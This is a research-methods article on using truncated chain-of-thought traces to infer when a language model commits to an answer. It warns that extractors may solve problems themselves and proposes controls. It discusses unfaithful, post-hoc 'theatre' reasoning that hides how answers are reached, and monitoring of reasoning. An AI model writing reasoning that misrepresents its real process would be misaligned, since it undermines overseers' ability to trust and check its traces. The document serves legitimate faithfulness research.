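# Testing whether an answer extractor reads a partial reasoning trace or solves the problem itself

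## How an extractor can report an answer that the trace does not contain

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. It may be four sentences long for a school arithmetic problem, or fill many pages for a competition mathematics problem, with false starts and repeated checks. Models often do better on hard problems when they write such traces. If the trace shows how the model reached its answer, a person or a second model can also search it for mistakes or bad intentions.

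It is an open question whether the text does show this, and researchers often study it by cutting the trace short. They keep the reasoning up to a chosen point, discard the rest and ask which answer the reasoning favours so far. Repeating this after every sentence gives a curve over the length of the trace, from which they hope to learn when the model settled on its answer, whether it switched answers on the way, and whether the later sentences contributed anything.

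The reasoner is the model whose reasoning researchers study. The partial trace is the reasoning text up to the point where researchers cut it, and the current answer is the one the reasoner favours at that point, right or wrong. Researchers cannot observe the current answer directly, so they need an extractor, which is a prompt or a model that reads the partial trace and reports an answer. The extractor may be another model, or it may be the reasoner itself if researchers close the reasoning at the cut and demand an immediate answer (forced answering).

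The extractor usually receives the question along with the partial trace. It may therefore answer the question without using the trace, in which case its report carries no information about the reasoning.

### Three routes to the same report

In one open-ended problem, a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of her 23 pupils. How many pencils does she have left? The answer is 15. Suppose a reasoner solves the problem three times, writing six sentences each time, and the researcher keeps the first three sentences of each attempt.

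In one case, the kept half of the trace reads, "Seven boxes hold 84 pencils. The pupils take 69. That leaves 15." The removed half only checks the arithmetic, so an extractor can report 15 by copying it from the kept half.

In another case, the kept half reads: "I will start with the boxes. Seven boxes of 12 hold 84 pencils. The pupils take 23 times 3, which is 69." The number 15 does not appear in this text, but an extractor can still report it by inferring the answer from the partial work, which here means subtracting 69 from 84.

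The kept half of the trace might instead be: "This is a question about pencils. A teacher buys some and hands some out. I need to find how many remain." These sentences add no information to the question. An extractor that reports 15 has solved the problem itself by doing both multiplications and the subtraction.

Only solving is extractor leakage, which is success that comes from the extractor's own ability to answer the question rather than from the trace. Copying and inferring both depend on the text at the cut. If we change the 84 in the partial work to 74, an extractor that infers will report 5, but one that solves will still report 15, regardless of the three sentences. If the reasoner itself made that error and was heading for 5, the solving extractor would answer the problem correctly but misreport where the reasoner was heading. Leakage can therefore raise or lower the measured match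 with the reasoner.

A single report of "15" is not enough to tell how the extractor reached it. A capable model that sees 84 and 69 may subtract them, or it may ignore them and solve the problem again from the boxes.

There is good evidence that models copy stated answers. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions with correct steps and a wrong final answer line. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63 to 100 percent of cases. The rate was 30 percent for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1 percent for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The large model's low rate is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model as an extractor. A model that does not copy the wrong answer has worked out the right one, and it may have done so from the steps or from the question.

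### Whether inference counts as reading

Whether subtracting 69 from 84 counts as reading depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Letting the extractor infer the answer is a fair way to test whether the partial trace holds enough information to determine it. But an inferred answer doesn't show that the reasoner had already arrived at 15, because the extractor did a step that the reasoner had not yet written. A study of early stopping, which tries to save computation by ending the reasoning once the answer is available, can accept inference and perhaps even solving, since it only needs a correct answer at the end.

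The difference between inferring an answer from the trace and solving the problem is also one of degree. An extractor that gets only "seven boxes hold 84 pencils" has more left to work out than one that needs a single subtraction. If the trace gives little enough, the extractor does most of the solving itself.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, offer the closest published measurement of how the mix of copying and solving varies by task. They split traces from three stronger models into ten segments each and gave increasingly long beginnings to four weaker models, which had to answer immediately. On AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers, 94.5 percent of the first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the correct answer, so the weaker models were mostly copying. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that relies on knowledge,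 64.4 percent came before that point. The weaker models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro also differed before they saw any of the trace, and their ranking stayed much the same as they saw more of it, which suggests that much of this early success came from solving the problems themselves.

ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many fields, fell in between. 40.1 percent of first correct answers came before the trace contained the complete answer. But by the time a model first got a puzzle right, the trace already contained an average of 82.8 percent of the answer's fields, so the extractor seems to have inferred only the small part that was missing.

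Those figures apply to forced answers. When Cheng and colleagues let the weaker models continue the reasoning before answering, 88 percent of first correct AIME answers came before the answer appeared in the trace. The models must have inferred some of these answers from useful partial work in the trace. But they solve 16 to 46 percent of the AIME problems using only their own reasoning, so they may have solved some of these problems themselves, and the 88 percent figure doesn't show how many.

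### Two uses of the word "leakage"

Cheng and colleagues use "answer leakage" to mean that the correct answer appears in the trace. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses the same term for hints that give the answer away. A judge model receives the correct answer and a hint, and decides whether the hint contains that answer or an equivalent expression. The judge's prompt also tells it not to solve the problem, which is meant to prevent leakage from the judge's own problem-solving while it checks for leakage in the hint.

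Cheng and colleagues use "leakage" to mean that the answer is in the text. When they attribute the AIME result to leakage, they mean that the weaker models read the answer off the trace, which is what an extractor should do. Extractor leakage is nearly the opposite, since the extractor supplies an answer that it did not get from the text. "Stated answer" is a safer name for what Cheng and colleagues measured.

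*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "leaked" in a related sense, for traces whose writer had seen the answer beforehand. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, models trained on these traces stated the correct answer within the first fifth of their reasoning in 45 to 49 percent of cases. The rate was still about 36 percent for models trained on traces whose writer had not seen the answer. A correct extraction from an early cut therefore does not prove extractor leakage, because the partial trace sometimes does contain the answer.

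### Early answering, and what "knew" can mean

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and named it early answering. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 traces per problem, with a mean length of four sentences. They cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, then had the same model answer from what remained. They reasoned that once the answer stopped changing, the rest of the trace was probably "post-hoc", meaning that the model produced it after the conclusion was inevitable.

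In one sample problem, 30 percent of a population owns a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of the whole population that owns at least four. The first sentence of the trace restates the 30 percent, the second restates the 24 percent, and the third multiplies them to get 7.2 percent. A correct forced answer after the first or second sentence would have to come from the question, because the trace has only repeated the question's figures by then.

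The model's accuracy without the trace sets a minimum for how often early answering will find matching answers across a test. Two sets of answers that are each right on 96 percent of questions must agree on at least 92 percent of them, regardless of the reasoning's effect. The table applies this arithmetic to the accuracies that Lanham and colleagues report. Their summary score, the area over the curve, is near zero when the answers at every cut match the final one.

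| Test | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Least possible agreement (%) | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | 0 | 0.44 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | 0 | 0.26 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 39 | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | 37 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 22 | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 66 | 0.07 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 88 | 90 | 78 | 0.05 |
| ARC (Easy) | 96 | 96 | 92 | 0.02 |

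Apart from TruthfulQA, the tests with the most "post-hoc" reasoning are the ones that the model can do without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied more on its reasoning in AQuA and LogiQA because it could not do those tests otherwise. They also caution that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, meaning true to the process that produced the answer.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) examined this further in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, using three families of open models. They took a simpler measure from the same 2023 paper, the rate at which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and corrected it for bias toward particular answer letters. The corrected measure rose so closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74) that they doubt it measures faithfulness.

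A flat curve supports the claim that the model could have answered after the first sentence if asked. It does not establish that the model had already settled on the answer and wrote the rest of the trace without needing it, because demanding an answer triggers a computation that may never have happened in the uninterrupted run. In the pencil example, an extractor that solves the problem itself will report 15 after "This is a question about pencils", and it would do the same after a sentence about the weather. If the extractor is a different model from the reasoner, the flat curve describes the extractor rather than the reasoner.

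*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information flowing from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. In an unfaithful model, information can take a shortcut from the prompt directly to the answer. Forcing an answer after cutting the trace early can show that this shortcut exists, but not whether the model used it when it was free to write the whole trace.

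Some scoring rules don't address that question. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) gives a trace a faithfulness score of 0 if the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and 1 if the answers differ. A trace therefore scores 0 when the model gets an easy question right both ways. The paper lists as a limitation that its probe tests whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it had a causal influence.

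### What researchers use it for in 2026

Early answering has since moved from short multiple-choice traces to long ones with open-ended answers, and from diagnosis to training. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combine early answering with readings of internal activations to argue that models are sometimes confident of their answer "immediately into reasoning". In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) use it to find the sentence after which the model's confidence in an answer rises most, on mathematics and logic puzzles as well as multiple-choice questions. They compare each forced answer with the reasoner's final answer, which may be wrong. They also drop every trace whose question the model answers correctly with no reasoning, which removes the most obvious cases of leakage.

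In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) use forced answers to label reasoning steps. Their "commitment point" is the first step after which a forced answer is correct, and they label every later step as theatre. They train a detector on these labels and use it to withhold reward from reasoning that it scores as theatrical. The definition starts at the first step and makes no allowance for questions the model can solve without a trace. If the model answers such a question correctly when forced to after step one, all the remaining steps count as theatre, including the ones that do the calculation. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that forced answering detects when an answer becomes extractable, not whether the visible reasoning entails or caused it.

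The 2025 paper *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* includes a manual check of shortened traces. One of its classes, "Unfaithful but Correct Stop", covers cases where the answer is right but the truncated reasoning does not support it. Extractor leakage would produce such cases.

The problem is likely to grow, because models are getting better at answering without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of the tasks that models can complete this way, in human working time. That length doubles about half as fast as the corresponding figure for software tasks with reasoning, which doubled every 182 days. Even so, questions that are too hard for an unaided extractor today may not remain too hard. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* applies the same approach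 to easy mathematics problems, but uses human times estimated by Claude Opus 4.5.

### The four controls

Researchers can test for extractor leakage by changing either the extractor's input or the extractor itself. When they change the input, the lift is the match rate on the real partial trace minus the match rate on the control.

- A question-only reader is the same extractor with the question and no trace, and it answers the question of how often the extractor would have given this answer anyway.
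- Shuffled traces put the right trace's sentences or words in random order, and foreign traces come from another question, model or run, so together they answer whether success depends on what this particular trace argues or whether its vocabulary, or any reasoning-like text, would do.
- An answer-masked trace is the right trace with every statement of the answer removed or replaced, and it answers whether the extractor can succeed with nothing to copy.
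- An extractor too weak to solve the task answers whether the trace can yield the answer to a reader that could not have worked it out alone.

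## Choosing the extractor, its computing budget and the target it is scored against

Each of these controls compares two match rates, so researchers first have to decide which answer the extractor's output should match. Scoring against the correct answer is convenient because benchmarks supply it, but an extractor that ignores the trace and solves the problem itself would also get full marks.

Suppose a reasoner answers 1,000 open-ended questions and gets 800 right, and researchers cut each trace just after it states an answer. One extractor reads the traces and always reports the reasoner's answer. Another ignores the traces and works from the questions alone. It solves 720 of the 800 questions the reasoner got right and 60 of the 200 the reasoner got wrong. On another 10 of those 200, it happens to give the same wrong answer as the reasoner. These invented numbers give the following match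 rates.

| Target | Extractor that ignores the trace | Extractor that reads perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all 1,000 questions | 78% | 80% |
| Reasoner's final answer, all 1,000 questions | 73% | 100% |
| Reasoner's final answer, the 200 questions it got wrong | 5% | 100% |

When the target is the correct answer, the scores of an extractor that reads everything and one that ignores the trace differ by only two points. The reasoner's final answer is a better target, but the extractor that ignores the trace still scores 73 percent, because it and the reasoner are both usually right and therefore usually agree. The questions that the reasoner got wrong are the most informative, because an extractor that solves the problem gives a different answer there from one that reads the trace.

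In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether one sum was larger than another and had it give its verdict at the end of a short reply. At every token before the verdict, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible verdicts. The model got 10 of 64 questions wrong. In eight of those ten cases, the probabilities had settled on the wrong verdict an average of about 19 tokens before it appeared. Scoring the measurement against the correct answers would have counted all eight as failures of the measurement.

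Wrong answers have their own limits as a test. A strong reasoner produces few of them, and they come mostly from hard questions, whose traces may be unlike the rest. An extractor from the same model family may make the same mistake from the question alone. With only two possible answers, as in Zhang and colleagues' task, the extractor and the reasoner always agree when both are wrong. Open-ended questions suit the test much better because they allow many different wrong answers.

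### Three stand-ins for the current answer

Using the reasoner's final answer as the target requires nothing extra and works for any answer format. Researchers can also use it without extracting anything. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures the probability that the reasoner assigns to its final answer at each cut and compares it with the probability after the full trace. This probability rose as the trace grew for nearly all the models tested.

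The final answer comes after the cut, and the reasoner may have changed its mind in between. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, forced an answer after every line of a trace. For a Qwen3 model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, 22.1 percent of questions had a correct forced answer somewhere along the trace but a wrong final answer. An extractor that read those earlier cuts perfectly would be marked wrong if researchers scored it against the final answer.

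That 22.1 percent probably overstates how often the model changed its answer, because the traces averaged about 125 lines and one lucky guess among four options is enough for a trace to count. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter more in multiple choice, but their image-based tests showed the pattern in 24 percent of free-form cases and 11 percent of multiple-choice ones. This is a fair reply, although the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

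An extractor can be scored against the answer the reasoner gives when forced to respond at the cut. This target has the right timing, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) records it after every step. However, the reasoner may have produced that answer only because it was forced to. The target also can't be used to check an extractor that is itself the forced reasoner, because that would compare the answer with itself.

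A single forced answer can also hide a lot of uncertainty. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the model's forced answers were spread over several candidates, including plausible ones that never appeared in 50 runs with free reasoning. The answer forced without any reasoning matched the most common answer reached with free reasoning on 67 percent of test questions.

The third stand-in is a distribution over final answers. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) samples several independent continuations from each cut and estimates how likely each final answer is. An extractor's score can then be the share of continuations that end in the answer it reports. If five of eight continuations of a pencil trace end in 5 and three end in 15, a report of 5 scores 0.625 and a report of 15 scores 0.375. The highest possible score at that cut is 0.625, so researchers should give this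 maximum alongside the extractor's score.

A distribution can also represent a reasoner that has no current answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) measures how often continuations of a partial solution reach the correct answer. Roughly a third of the ambiguous partial solutions still had success rates between 0.3 and 0.6 after eight attempts, so any single answer would misdescribe the reasoner's state at those points.

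The continuations must be sampled randomly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that always picks its most probable next token will reproduce the rest of the original trace, so its answer will appear settled from the first word. Sampling continuations takes far more tokens than forcing an immediate answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) used 405,150 tokens for 192 continuations, or about 2,100 each, and limited each forced answer to 48. Eight samples also give only a rough estimate at any one cut. If six of the eight agree, a standard 95 percent interval for the true share runs from 41 to 93 percent.

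For most studies, the reasoner's final answer is the sensible main target, and it helps to report a separate match rate for the questions the reasoner got wrong. Resampling a subset of the cuts shows how often the final answer does not reflect the reasoner's earlier state. A study of what the reasoner would answer if stopped needs the forced answer as its target instead.

### The reasoner or a separate model

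When the reasoner serves as its own extractor, the measurement concerns only one model. But the extractor can then solve whatever the reasoner can solve without further reasoning, and researchers cannot replace it with a weaker model. They also cannot remove the question without changing the input that produced the trace.

A separate extractor can be a model too weak to solve the task, and it can work from the trace alone. However, its output reflects what the text conveys to a reader other than the reasoner. It may miss an abbreviation that the reasoner would have followed, or draw a conclusion that the reasoner would not have drawn.

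Some studies use both in sequence. Caldarella and colleagues first force the reasoner to answer by adding a line that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". A separate 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then picks the answer out of the resulting text without seeing the question. Leakage can easily occur at the first stage, because the reasoner has the question and must give an answer. The second model has much less opportunity to solve the problem itself.

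They also checked whether the choice of second model mattered. Using one reasoner on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, they varied the random seed, the wording of the forcing line and the model that picked out the answer, with Qwen3.5-4B as the alternative model. They compared where each run first found a correct answer. The rankings of questions agreed closely across these changes, and the wording of the forcing line made the most difference.

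This check tests for errors in picking out the answer, but not for extractor leakage, because the same reasoner produced the forced answers in every run. Agreement between two extractors wouldn't rule out leakage even if both had seen the question, since two good solvers would also agree. A second extractor is more useful if it is much better or much worse than the first at solving the task.

### Hiding the question

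The simplest way to stop a separate extractor from answering the question itself is not to show it the question. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, withheld the question from their extractor after noticing this problem in their own scoring. They altered the internal activations of small Llama and Gemma models to make them behave like a mathematics teacher or a quiz contestant, and measured whether accuracy improved. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did not keep to a fixed answer format, so GPT-4o extracted the answer from each response.

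Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4o "can occasionally answer the question itself" when the response contains no clear answer. That would have credited the small models with GPT-4o's arithmetic. They therefore gave GPT-4o only the response and told it to stick to the original model's answer "instead of answering the question yourself". They don't report how often GPT-4o had answered a question itself, or how much each change helped.

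Their responses were whole attempts, limited to 150 tokens. Partial traces are harder because far more of them contain no clear answer, so the extractor has more chances to supply one itself.

Hiding the question works only if the trace does not repeat it. Many traces begin by restating the problem, as the one about televisions does. A reader of that trace could probably guess what to multiply without seeing the question. Researchers can remove the restatement or start their curve after it, but they should at least count how many traces contain one.

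Hiding the question and its options can also lower the score of an extractor that reads traces well. In multiple choice, a trace may settle on "television" without giving its letter, and an extractor that can't see the options can't report "C". The extractor can be shown the options without the question, although some sets of options reveal the question. In open-ended problems, the main risk is that the extractor reports an intermediate result. For example, it may report 84 because it doesn't know that the question asks for the number of leftover pencils. Telling the extractor to expect a number, as Wang and colleagues did, fixes the format but doesn't prevent this mistake. Running the extractor both with and without the question shows how much hiding the question affects the results.

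### Letting the extractor reply "not yet determined"

A trace that is cut early often doesn't favour any answer yet, so an extractor that must always name one can guess best by solving the problem itself. Allowing it to reply "not yet determined" removes the need to guess.

Boppana and colleagues gave this option to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the separate model they used to read partial traces. It could reply with one of four letters or "N/A". They instructed it to use only evidence from the reasoning so far, and warned it that models often review all the options early on. The warning was meant to prevent a different error, mistaking the first option discussed for the favoured one.

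The same prompt asked which answer the reasoner was most likely to end up choosing. On an easy question, this works against the instruction to rely on the text, because a reasoner that is usually right will most likely choose the correct answer, and an extractor that can solve the question can make a good prediction without reading the trace. Asking which answer the text favours so far gives the extractor less reason to solve the question, but it requires a target other than the reasoner's final answer, because the reasoner may later change its mind.

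Counting every "not yet determined" as a miss can undo the benefit of allowing that response. Suppose that, on 200 early cuts, one extractor always answers and matches the target 140 times, while another answers only 20 times and matches 19. The first scores 70 percent and the second 9.5 percent, so a researcher choosing between them by score will pick the one that guesses. It is better to report how often each extractor answers and how often its answers match, which here gives 100 and 70 percent for the first and 10 and 95 percent for the second.

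A model can still solve the question itself and report the result as if it had read it in the trace. Models also differ in how much evidence they need before giving an answer, so two extractors can produce different curves from the same traces. Forced answering usually doesn't let the reasoner withhold an answer, since it must complete a sentence that already introduces one.

### How much the extractor may compute

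An extractor that is allowed to generate more tokens can do more of the reasoning itself. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) measured how large this effect can be by comparing forced answering with free continuation from the same cutoff points in the trace.

Their main test used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on. For free continuation, they sampled eight continuations from each cut and called a problem recoverable if at least 75 percent of the continuations reached the correct answer. For forced answering, they added a sentence announcing the final answer and allowed at most 64 tokens. With the first 10 percent of the trace, 70 percent of the problems were recoverable, but forced answering got only 34 percent right.

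One failure was on a problem that asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations got it right, but the forced answer was 50. Another failure was on a problem that defines f(x) = 2^x and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. The forced answer was 4, which is only f(f(1)). The extractor may have found a real intermediate result, but that result doesn't show which answer the reasoner was heading for.

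Wang and Zhu relate this gap to the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let *a* be the correct answer, let P_free be the distribution of outcomes under free continuation and let P_forced be the distribution once the forcing sentence is in place. Then

P_free(*a*) − P_forced(*a*) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced).

The distance is the maximum difference over all events, and "the outcome is *a*" is one of those events, so the distance cannot be smaller than the difference on it. A measured gap is therefore a lower limit on how much forcing changes what the model does. For Qwen3-32B, Wang and Zhu give this limit as 0.54 at the 10 percent cut and 0.05 at the 70 percent cut. The 0.54 doesn't match the difference between 70 and 34 percent, which is 0.36, and elsewhere they give 75 and 82 percent for free continuation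 at the same cut, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it cannot explain the gap. Wang and Zhu argue that the forcing sentence pushes the model into unfamiliar text. The sentence's wording does matter. On 100 problems, forced accuracy ranged from 5 to 41 percent across five versions of the sentence, while free continuation stayed at 80 percent. But free continuation also used about 2,300 tokens per attempt, compared with at most 64 for the forced answer, so much of the gap may come from working through the rest of the problem.

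*VERS* (2026) shows how much the answering stage can affect accuracy. It stops a model once four forced answers in a row agree. That agreed answer was correct on 39.5 percent of questions. Closing the reasoning at the same point and letting the model write out an answer, with no further thinking tokens, raised accuracy to 49.4 percent. Both procedures could be described as taking "the model's answer at the cut", so researchers should state which one they used and how many tokens it allowed.

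### Why recoverable does not mean already decided

Wang and Zhu's baseline without a trace makes it hard to accept their subtitle's claim that models "know the answer before they can say it". On the problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch was right 87.6 percent of the time. Continuations from the 10 percent cut were right 89.0 percent of the time, so the first tenth of the trace added 1.4 points. The score from scratch doesn't show that the model had decided on its answer before writing anything, so the similar score at the 10 percent cut is weak evidence that it had decided by then.

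The baseline may even be too low. On all 500 problems, Wang and Zhu report 82 percent for a single attempt but only 71.8 percent for a majority vote over eight full attempts, although voting normally raises the score.

They take the result to mean that the early trace contains what the model has already computed. The simpler explanation is that the model can solve these problems from almost any starting point. This would also explain why replacing 30 percent of the tokens in the early trace with random ones lowered the success of free continuation by only 2.8 points. They conclude from the small drop that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but corrupting the text would also have little effect if the model hardly needed it.

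The trace's contribution is clearer at later cuts. With the trace cut halfway, free continuation scored 6.4 points above the no-trace baseline on MATH-500, and the corresponding gain for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA was 8.8 points.

In a sample of 100 problems, Wang and Zhu measured how often the eight continuations agreed with one another, whether or not they were correct. On the 83 problems that the model could solve, agreement was already 99 percent at the first cut, so it could barely rise. On the other 17, it rose from 67 percent at the 10 percent cut to 87 percent halfway through. The longer trace seems to have steered the model towards a particular wrong answer. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but scoring against the correct answer would have missed this change.

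Eight continuations also give a weaker guarantee than Wang and Zhu claim. They state that the measured success rate lies within 25 percentage points of the true one with a probability of at least 91 percent. For eight samples, the inequality they cite guarantees a probability of only 1 − 2e^(−1), or about 26 percent.

### Reasoning that continues after the cut

A token limit is necessary even when researchers close the reasoning explicitly. Many reasoning models mark the end of their reasoning with a special token, and forced answering often works by inserting that token early. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some models keep reasoning after the token is inserted. They tested four models on five benchmarks, with two methods for choosing when to stop, and counted how often the model later generated a second end-of-reasoning token.

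With one of these methods, this happened in 33.9 percent of cases for QwQ-32B and 16.3 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged over the benchmarks. The other two models averaged below 3 percent with either method. For the distilled model on MATH-500, it never happened when the model had ended its reasoning naturally. It happened most often, in about 40 percent of cases, when the cut had removed over 90 percent of the reasoning. An extractor is therefore most likely to go on solving after an early cut, when it has the least to read.

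The additional text looks like ordinary reasoning. In the affected cases on AIME, the distilled model wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before the second token, including 22 uses of "Wait", and 463 tokens after it. When Koh and colleagues strengthened the model's attention to the inserted token, the model stopped properly more often, but its accuracy on the affected MATH-500 problems fell from 91.9 to 79.8 percent. The additional reasoning had therefore probably supplied some of the correct answers.

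Researchers who record only the last answer would count all of this as information from the partial trace. They can catch the problem by recording the length of every forced reply and searching for a second end-of-reasoning token. For multiple-choice questions, they can also limit the reply to one token, as Boppana and colleagues did. Open-ended answers need more tokens, but a number rarely needs more than 20. Even with a one-token limit, the model can still solve any problem that it can solve without writing out its reasoning.

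### An extractor prompt for open-ended answers

The prompt below is for a separate extractor and a question with a numerical answer. The extractor must report the current answer, and inferring an answer does not count as reading it.

| Line of the prompt | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| "Below is the beginning of someone's work on a problem. You will not see the problem itself." | Solving from the question. It also tells the extractor that the gap is deliberate, so that it doesn't try to reconstruct the problem. |
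| "Report the answer that the work favours at the point where it stops, even if you think it is wrong." | Correcting the reasoner's mistakes, and predicting where the reasoning will end up. |
| "Do not carry out any calculation or step that is missing from the text." | Finishing the problem from partial work. |
| "An intermediate result is not an answer. Neither is an answer that the writer has since rejected." | Reporting 84 in the pencil problem, or a first attempt that the reasoner has abandoned. |
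| "If the text does not yet favour an answer, reply NOT YET DETERMINED. This will often be the right reply." | Guessing in order to have something to report. |
| "Otherwise, copy the shortest passage that states the answer, then give the answer as a single number." | Answers with no basis in the text. A program can check that the passage occurs in the trace and contains the number. |
| "Write nothing else." | Reasoning inside the reply. |

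Most of these lines are only requests, which a capable model may ignore. Researchers can enforce some restrictions themselves by withholding the question, checking the copied passage, and limiting the reply to about 60 tokens with any reasoning mode switched off. If inference does count as reading, the third line should instead allow steps that the text has already set up, and the copied passage should show the partial work.

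The three pencil traces can serve as a quick test of an extractor. Given the trace that ends "That leaves 15", the extractor should return 15, and one that fails here cannot read well enough to be useful. Given the trace that stops at 84 and 69, it should return NOT YET DETERMINED, so a reply of 15 means that it did the subtraction despite the instruction. It should also return NOT YET DETERMINED for the trace that only describes the problem. That trace contains none of the numbers, so a reply of 15 would suggest that the extractor had received the question some other way.

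## The question-only reader

The first control measures how often an extractor would match the target if it had no trace to read.

### Running the control

The question-only reader should differ from the extractor only in having no trace. It uses the same model, prompt, answer format, token limit and sampling temperature, but the space for the partial trace is empty. If the reasoning model is also the extractor, researchers close the reasoning as soon as it opens and then add the usual sentence that forces an answer.

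Each question needs several samples, because a model may answer it correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Ten is a reasonable number, but an extractor that never matches the target in ten attempts at a question could still have a true match rate of up to about 31 percent on it. For multiple choice, researchers can instead read the probabilities of the answer letters from a single pass.

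The token limit has a large effect on a question-only reader's accuracy. Garcia tested the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The model got 1.5 percent right when it had to answer before writing any reasoning, and 56 percent when it could write a full solution. An extractor that may write at length therefore needs to be compared with a question-only reader that may do the same. Otherwise, researchers could credit the trace with more than 50 percentage points of accuracy that the extractor could have reached by its own reasoning.

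If the prompt allows the reply "not yet determined", running the control both with and without that option is useful. With the option, an extractor that follows its instructions will give that reply to almost every empty trace. Without it, the extractor has to answer, and its score shows how often it can get the answer right from the question alone. An extractor that scores near zero on the first run and 80 percent on the second is following its instructions, but if it stopped, it could answer most of the questions without using the trace.

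### The question-solvability confound

Garcia gives this problem a formal definition. The setting is a type of experiment that damages one step of a worked solution and measures the fall in accuracy. If a model can answer from the question alone, the damage makes little difference, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the step was unimportant. Let acc_chain be the model's accuracy with the solution and acc_question its accuracy with the question alone. A set of problems suffers from the "question-solvability confound" when

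acc_chain − acc_question ≤ ε,

where ε is a small threshold. The matching "control requirement" is that the gap must exceed some meaningful minimum and that a statistical test must reject the hypothesis of equal accuracies. Garcia recommends a paired test, which compares the two results on each question, with p below 0.05.

Qwen 2.5-3B easily met the requirement on 100 GSM8K problems, answering 97 percent correctly with the worked solution and 6 percent without it. Garcia also tested it on Hard-v3, a set of 60 synthetic problems whose solutions do not end by stating the answer. The gap between the two conditions there was only 10 points and was not significant (p = 0.18). Phi-3-mini, a model of similar size, had a gap of 56.7 points on the same problems.

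A gap between averages doesn't show which questions changed. Garcia tests significance with a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would split the questions where the two conditions give different results so unevenly. Only one set of counts fits each pair of published accuracies and its p-value, so we can work backwards to the results below.

| Problems and model | Right both ways | Right only with the solution | Right only without it | Wrong both ways |
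|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-v3, Phi-3-mini | 11 | 37 | 3 | 9 |
| Hard-v3, Qwen 2.5-3B | 1 | 10 | 4 | 45 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3-mini | 7 | 27 | 9 | 57 |

Qwen 2.5-3B solved five Hard-v3 problems from the question alone, but got four of those wrong when it also had the solution. The 10-point gap therefore comes from ten gains and four losses. An extractor with six gains and no losses would have the same gap but be a more reliable reader.

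The Qwen result also shows a weakness in the definition. By Garcia's criterion, Hard-v3 has the question-solvability confound for this model, yet the model could solve only 8 percent of the problems alone. The gap between its two scores is small because it got only 18 percent right even with the solution, as Garcia acknowledges. A small gap can mean that the extractor doesn't need the trace or that it can't use it, and these problems need opposite remedies. A positive control can distinguish these cases. Phi-3-mini would fail such a control on GSM8K, because it got only 34 percent right even with solutions that state the answer in their last line.

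A significance test isn't enough on its own, because a statistically significant gain can be small. Suppose an extractor matches the target on 900 of 1,000 questions without the trace and on 920 with it, gaining 30 matches and losing 10. The sign test gives p = 0.002, but the trace has improved the match rate by only two percentage points. Researchers should report the size of the gap and the numbers of gains and losses along with the p-value.

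Every extractor needs its own question-only control. In the Qwen 2.5 family, question-only accuracy on GSM8K was 5 to 10 percent at 7 billion parameters, 27 percent at 14 billion and 30 percent at 32 billion. Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, scored zero on 100 problems. This score is surprisingly low next to the Qwen model of the same size, and it may reflect the format of the replies rather than a complete inability to solve the problems. Any very low score is worth checking against a sample of the question-only replies before trusting it.

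The 30 percent figure also helps explain why the 32-billion-parameter model so rarely copied a wrong final line. The model gave the correct answer 94 percent of the time despite that line, far more often than it could from the question alone, so many of those answers must have come from the worked steps.

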